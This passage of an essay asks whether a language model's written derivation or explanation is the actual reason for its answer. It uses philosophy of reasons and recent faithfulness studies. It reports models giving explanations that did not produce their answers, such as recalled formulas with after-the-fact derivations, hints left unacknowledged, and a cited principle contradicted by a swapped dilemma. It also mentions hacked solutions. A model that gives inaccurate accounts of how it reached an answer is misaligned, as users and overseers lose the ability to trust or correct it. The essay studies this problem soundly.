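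The most likely explanation differs from case to case. Llama 4 Maverick had just written the wrong entry for d, so it seems unlikely that it then did the same calculation correctly without writing it out. It more likely recalled the result. The model with the elastic rope wrote that it was recalling. Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to judge, because Liu and colleagues let models reason before replying wherever they could. The "careful sign tracking" may have taken place in reasoning that the displayed solution left out, or it may be a phrase that papers use when an author has checked the signs.

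A researcher could help test whether the model needed its derivation by turning off hidden reasoning, where the model allows it, and asking immediately for the formula for an altered problem whose answer is unlikely to be in print. If the model still answers correctly, it can work out the formula without writing the steps, and it may not have needed the derivation it wrote for the original problem. If it answers only the famous version correctly, it more likely recalled that formula.

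### Honest slips and borrowed proofs

People also make mistakes in derivations that end correctly. They drop a minus sign on one line and restore it on the next, or make two errors that cancel. Ren and colleagues found that models' honest solutions contain errors too. Their program for checking each step flagged local slips in 53% of 117 correct solutions that their judge considered clean. It also passed 14.7% of 109 hacked solutions, since a shortcut can be free of errors. An error in a derivation is therefore weak evidence of recall unless, as with the determinant, it should have changed the formula and the model instead wrote a correct result that didn't follow from the earlier steps.

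A sound derivation is also weak evidence that the model used it to reach the formula. For something as well known as the handshake problem, a strong model could probably recall a sound derivation or work backwards from the formula to construct one.

The researcher can combine the tests by taking the problem about guests in threes, letting the model write its derivation, and editing an early line. If the original derivation was correct, the model probably didn't recall it whole. If the edit carries through to the formula, the model used what it had written. But a good model may notice the edit and correct it, as GPT-4 may have done with the corrupted word problems.

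She can reduce this risk by inserting a convention instead of a mistake. For the original handshake problem, she could insert a line saying that each handshake counts once for each person in it. The line isn't false, so the model has less reason to correct it, and the formula should become n(n-1). A model that divides by two anyway has gone back to the familiar result, as Kimi-K3 did with its charge.

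## When an explanation counts as the reason for an answer

Editing a derivation can show that a formula depends on the lines above it. But someone who asks a model why it divided by two usually wants its reason, and a cause is not always a reason. Philosophers have studied the same problem in people, who can have a good reason for an answer but give that answer for a different reason.

### Supporting and operative reasons

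Suppose two students answer the handshake problem with n(n-1)/2, and both can explain that n(n-1) counts every handshake twice. One halved the total because they noticed the double count. The other copied the formula from a friend and would have copied whatever the friend had written. The explanation justifies the formula equally well in both cases, but only the first student gave the formula for that reason.

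A supporting reason is a fact that counts in favor of an answer, no matter who gives the answer. An operative reason is a reason why someone actually gave the answer. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Donald Davidson points out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. For example, a driver who raises his arm near a turning has a reason to signal, but he may have raised it for a different reason.

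When Davidson wrote, many philosophers thought that reasons explain an action by making sense of it, not by causing it. Davidson replied that this leaves the word "because" unexplained, and concluded that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought only a causal account could identify which of our many reasons moved us to act. The handshake formula also has more than one argument for it, since adding up each person's new handshakes supports it as well as the double count does. *Reasons for Action* (2011) attributes some confusion to Davidson's answer and proposes a different account, which still gives the agent's own reasons a role.

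Davidson also noticed that people often explain an action by stating a fact that would justify it. In one of his examples, a man who is asked about his boots says, "The paper said it was going to snow." He is justifying the boots and also telling the listener what led him to put them on. When a model writes "Because n(n-1) counts every handshake twice," a reader can likewise take it as both a justification of the formula and a report of what led the model to it.

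An operative reason can also be a bad one. If a man steps on your toes because he believes you stepped on his, the belief explains what he did even if it is false. If a model halves the number of presents because of a mistaken inference that the total counts each present twice, that inference is an operative reason for its formula but not a supporting one.

### Basing a belief on a reason

Philosophers of knowledge draw the same distinction for beliefs. The basing relation is their term for the relation between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports a general view that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, though being based on a reason isn't enough to justify it. The student who copied the formula has a good argument for it, but her belief isn't based on that argument.

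*Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend because a fortune cookie said so, with Jessie, whose brain lesion made some beliefs pop into her head. Bobby has a poor reason for his belief, while Jessie has no reason for hers, although the lesion is a reason why she has them. If the phrase "shakes hands" triggers a stored formula in a model, the phrase resembles the lesion. More charitably, the model is like someone who believes the formula because she read it in a textbook. That is a respectable basis for believing it, and perhaps a more reliable one than her own algebra, but it is not the double-counting argument.

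Most accounts of basing require the reason to cause the belief, but causing it isn't enough. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for the second belief. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

Something similar could happen in a derivation. Suppose a model writes that n(n-1) counts every handshake twice, and the word "twice" makes "/2" more likely only because the two often appear close together in training texts. Editing that word could then change the formula, even though the model didn't use the double count to infer that it should divide by 2. A researcher could check for this by adding an irrelevant sentence to the presents problem, such as "The host checked the guest list twice." If the model now halves the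 number of presents, it is probably reacting to the word.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude deviant chains. Kevin McCain requires the reason to cause the belief directly. This excludes the Sylvia case, because the scalded leg comes between the cause and the belief, but it also means the conclusion of a long argument rests only on the last step. That consequence matters less for language models, since a model can read the first line of a derivation directly when it writes the formula. But the accidental effect of "twice" is also direct, so McCain's condition doesn't exclude it.

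Ru Ye's proposal in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* does better here. Ye argues that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. We can test a model for this by stating in the question that each handshake counts once for each person in it. A line about double counting then gives no reason to halve the total. A model that stops halving is responding to what the line supports, while one that still halves may be responding to the word "twice".

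John Turri suggests that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes it in a way that manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of making a certain kind of inference. The corresponding trait in a model would be a tendency to divide by k whenever a total counts everything k times, for any k and any kind of object. One edited derivation isn't enough to establish this tendency, but a few dozen with different numbers and settings might be.

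### Reasons that did not cause the belief

Other accounts of basing don't require causation. Bondy (2017) describes three in *Epistemic basing relation*. On the first, a person's belief is based on a reason if the reason seems good to her. On the second, it is based on a reason if she would tend to revise or give up the belief after losing that reason. On the third, it is based on the reasons she would give if someone asked her to defend it.

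The best-known case against causal accounts is Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer. Everyone believes that the lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer completely trusts fortune-telling cards, and he believes the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated argument that proves the same thing. He recognizes that the argument is correct, but the murders are so grisly that without the cards he couldn't bring himself to accept its conclusion. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because he finds it wrong to say that someone knows something he believes solely because of cards.

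A model that recalls n(n-1)/2 and can also follow the double count is in a similar position to the lawyer. Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer by also counting reasons that would have caused the belief if its actual cause had been missing. By that standard, a model could base a recalled formula on the double count if it would have worked the formula out that way had recall failed. A researcher could test this roughly with the guests who arrive in threes, where recall is likely to fail. A model that passes has a second way to reach the answer, but that method didn't produce the original answer, so it can't explain a mistake in it.

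### An argument from separate matches

The argument against taking a model's explanation as its reason has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An explanation gives the model's reason for a formula only if the fact it mentions helped the model produce the formula.
2. If the formula and the explanation come from separate matches, that fact did not help the model produce the formula.
3. A reader can't tell from the text of a reply whether the two came from separate matches.
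4. So a good explanation does not by itself entitle a reader to treat it as the model's reason.

The conclusion is compatible with most explanations being true accounts of why the model answered as it did.

**Does a reason have to be a cause?** Someone who prefers the third of Bondy's accounts will reject premise 1, because on that account the defense a model offers when asked is its reason. But if a researcher wrote and planted the formula that the model defends, the defense can't be the model's reason for giving it. At most, it is a reason the model now stands by the formula.

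*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* raises a different objection. People who ask "why did you say that?" usually want facts that, if true, would make the answer make sense, not a trace of the activations behind it. People don't report the firing of their neurons when asked this either. A model's explanation is therefore not defective for being about handshakes rather than the model's internal workings.

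This is a fair point about machinery, but premise 1 doesn't require a trace. By causes, Davidson meant beliefs and desires. The first student can truthfully say that she halved the total because of the double count while knowing nothing about her brain. The truth of her explanation depends on whether the fact about handshakes made a difference to her formula. The two students share the same supporting reasons, which are facts that would make sense of an answer. The paper also suggests that human explanation works the same way as a model's, but it reports no experiments on this.

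A third objection is that a language model has no beliefs and so can't have reasons. If that is right, no explanation a model gives can be the reason for its answer. But a model could still compute that order doesn't matter, and the practical question would be whether that result affects its formula.

Premise 2 should concern only what happens between the question and the answer. In one sense, the double count did help produce the model's formula, because mathematicians divided by two to correct for it and the model learned the result from their textbooks. But it was the mathematicians' reason, just as it may have been the reason of the friend whose formula the second student copied. If the question changes to presents, a mathematician stops halving, but a model that only inherited the formula continues to halve.

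It also applies only to matches. If a model works out twice that order doesn't matter, once for the formula and once for the explanation, the explanation still mentions a fact that helped produce the formula, so it could correctly give the model's reason even though only the question connects the two computations.

Joint matches are harder to classify. A model may recall a textbook passage in which the double count comes first and the formula second. Writing the argument then helps the model produce the formula, because each line makes the next more likely. But each line of a poem also helps a person reciting it remember the next, without being a reason for it. A simple causal account would count the argument as the reason for the formula, but Ye's condition would not, because the model would recall the formula from the passage whether or not the argument supported it. The argument from separate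 matches doesn't cover joint matches, but a reader has little reason to trust joint matches more, because a model that recites the passage for handshakes may also recite it for presents.

**Clues in the text.** Premise 3 has exceptions. If a correct formula follows a derivation that doesn't support it, the reader can see that something other than the derivation must have contributed. But this clue appears only when the explanation is bad. A good explanation of an unusual problem can also be informative, since the model is unlikely to have read that explanation anywhere, but the reader is then relying partly on a guess about the training data.

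**How much a good explanation should count.** Even if the text can't settle the matter, a good explanation might make it more likely that the model reasoned its way to the formula. Suppose a reader initially thinks a shared process and separate matches equally likely. If a model gives a good explanation of the ordinary handshake formula 95% of the time under a shared process and 85% of the time under separate matches, then after reading one she should put the probability of a shared process at

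0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 0.53,

which is hardly any change from 0.5. For the guests in threes, the rates might be 90% and 10%, and the same calculation gives 0.90. These rates are invented, but they show why a fluent explanation is weakest as evidence for the formulas that textbooks explain most often.

### People also misreport their reasons

The argument may seem to demand too much of models if people often get their own reasons wrong. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. It describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair farthest to the right. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

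Studies of split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, provide a more extreme case. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken claw on the side of his visual field that reached his left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snowy scene on the side that reached his right. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left to a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not received the image of the snow, so it produced a reason that fitted the information it had. A model is in a similar position if it has only the question and the visible answer to work from.

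These findings show that people meet the standard less often than they think, but the standard stays the same. When shoppers in the stockings experiment said they chose for the quality of the fabric, we conclude that they were mistaken about their reason. That conclusion assumes that a reason has to have made a difference to the choice.

Still, a language model's explanation is weaker evidence than a student's that the argument it gives is the one it used. A student who can explain the double count has probably seen a few dozen such arguments at most, and had to understand them to remember them, while a language model may have read thousands. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's accounts of themselves resemble what outside observers would guess. Researchers can test whether this is also true of a model by checking whether its account of itself is any better than another model's account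 of it.

### What a reader loses

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the explanation was the reason for the answer. A reader who only wants to know whether n(n-1)/2 is correct can check the double count herself. For harder results, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. It will accept a valid proof whether the author worked it out, copied it or wrote it after guessing the result.

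Some proofs even presuppose the formula. A proof by induction shows that n(n-1)/2 gives zero handshakes for one person, and that if it is right for n people, it is right for n + 1. The new person shakes n hands, and n(n-1)/2 + n = n(n+1)/2, which is what the formula gives for n + 1 people. The proof is complete, but because it starts with the formula, it can't show how anyone found it. A proof checker also checks only the formal statement it receives, so someone still has to make sure that the statement describes handshakes and not presents.

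Where an explanation comes from matters when the reader wants to rely on the model for other questions. If the model halves because of the double count, she can expect it to stop halving when the question is about presents. The explanation gives her no grounds for that prediction if it came from a separate match.

She also needs to know the operative reason in order to correct a mistake. Suppose the model answers 45 to the presents problem and explains that the total counts each present twice. If that is why it halved the total, pointing out that Anna and Ben give each other two different presents should correct both the explanation and the formula. If the formula and explanation come from separate processes, the model may accept the correction and rewrite the explanation but keep the wrong formula. A developer who then trained the model on better explanations might not fix its formulas.

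Teachers give marks for showing working because it suggests that the student could solve the next problem too. A user who concludes that a model understands a problem because it explained its answer is making the same inference, which fails if the model didn't use the explained method to get that answer.

### Do explanations help to predict a model?

The best evidence on prediction comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to explain each answer. Five other models then tried to predict, with and without the explanation, how the original model would answer a similar question, such as one about a patient of a different age. The test covered 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets.

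The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

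Any sensible explanation might help in this way, whether or not it reflects the model's reasons. So Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
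| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped the predictors more than another model's did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This suggests that they contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. Part of the advantage may come from hidden reasoning, although the Gemma models don't use any and still had an advantage. But between 88% and 95% of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation (last column), so most of what helped the predictors was what any capable model would say in support of the answer.

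Between about 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so that principle alone didn't decide the first answer. Some of these failures could come from random variation in the models' answers, but Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with the 35.6% they measured.

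*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared explanations written before the answer with explanations written after it. Three small models answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5-mini tried to predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points.

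We would expect that difference if models use the reasoning they write first. But the reasoning also contains more information about the passage. In one case it helped GPT-5-mini predict the answer to a question about an Office of Eastern Medicine because it included the fact that no such office appears in the passage. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

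Neither study used formulas, but the same method would work for them. A researcher could ask a model for the handshake formula and an explanation, then have a predictor guess, for each of 100 changed problems, whether the model will divide by two. Suppose the predictor is right on 70 problems without an explanation, 76 with an explanation from another model that gave the same formula, and 82 with the model's own explanation. The other model's explanation cuts the predictor's 30 errors by 20%, and the model's own cuts them by 40%. That difference would be evidence that the explanation reflects how the model finds its formulas. The researcher would have to compare explanations of similar quality, because a clumsy one might help the predictor only by showing that the model is weak. She would also need problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, because if it always answers correctly, the predictor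 can simply solve the problems without an explanation.

### Training models to report what mattered

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether something influenced its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models trivia questions, each with a suggested answer, and asked them to name any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in those four runs.

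Nine of eleven leading models credited influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited them in 71% of cases, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so it was right about 35% of those. Its average accuracy across the two kinds was 53%, while random answers would score 50%. The best of the eleven scored 66%.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models on their own answers, after correcting the final statement to match what the repeated runs had shown. The models' scores rose from 49–80% to 85–90%. When the researchers instead trained a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, it scored 74% in the reasoning but only 50% in the statement that users see.

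A model could do well on this test by learning which questions it usually can't answer, without detecting anything about how it produced a particular answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore do not claim that the models are introspecting.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that access to the model's own workings helps. Besides training models to describe features, they trained copies of Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of interventions on the original. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the copy had to predict whether and how the original's answer would change without the hint. In the other, the copy had to predict the effect of replacing part of the original's internal state, for instance with state from a sentence about Rome as the original completes "Paris is the capital of".

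| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Patching the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were right about both whether the answer would change and what it would become. The untrained model's low scores suggest that an ordinary model can't reliably make such predictions without being trained to. Qwen's advantage over Llama after the same training suggests that it helps to have internal workings similar to those of the model being predicted, although the trained copy was describing the original model rather than explaining its own answer.

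These tasks come closer to operative reasons than ordinary explanations do, because the right response depends on what affected the model's answer. Researchers could extend them to formulas by patching a model's result for whether order matters, recording whether "/2" disappears, and training the model to predict whether it will. But the training might have to cover many kinds of influence. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, its score for reporting the influence of a software tool's output fell from 72% to 53%. Likewise, a model that had learned to report relying on the double count might not mention relying on a formula in the user's question.
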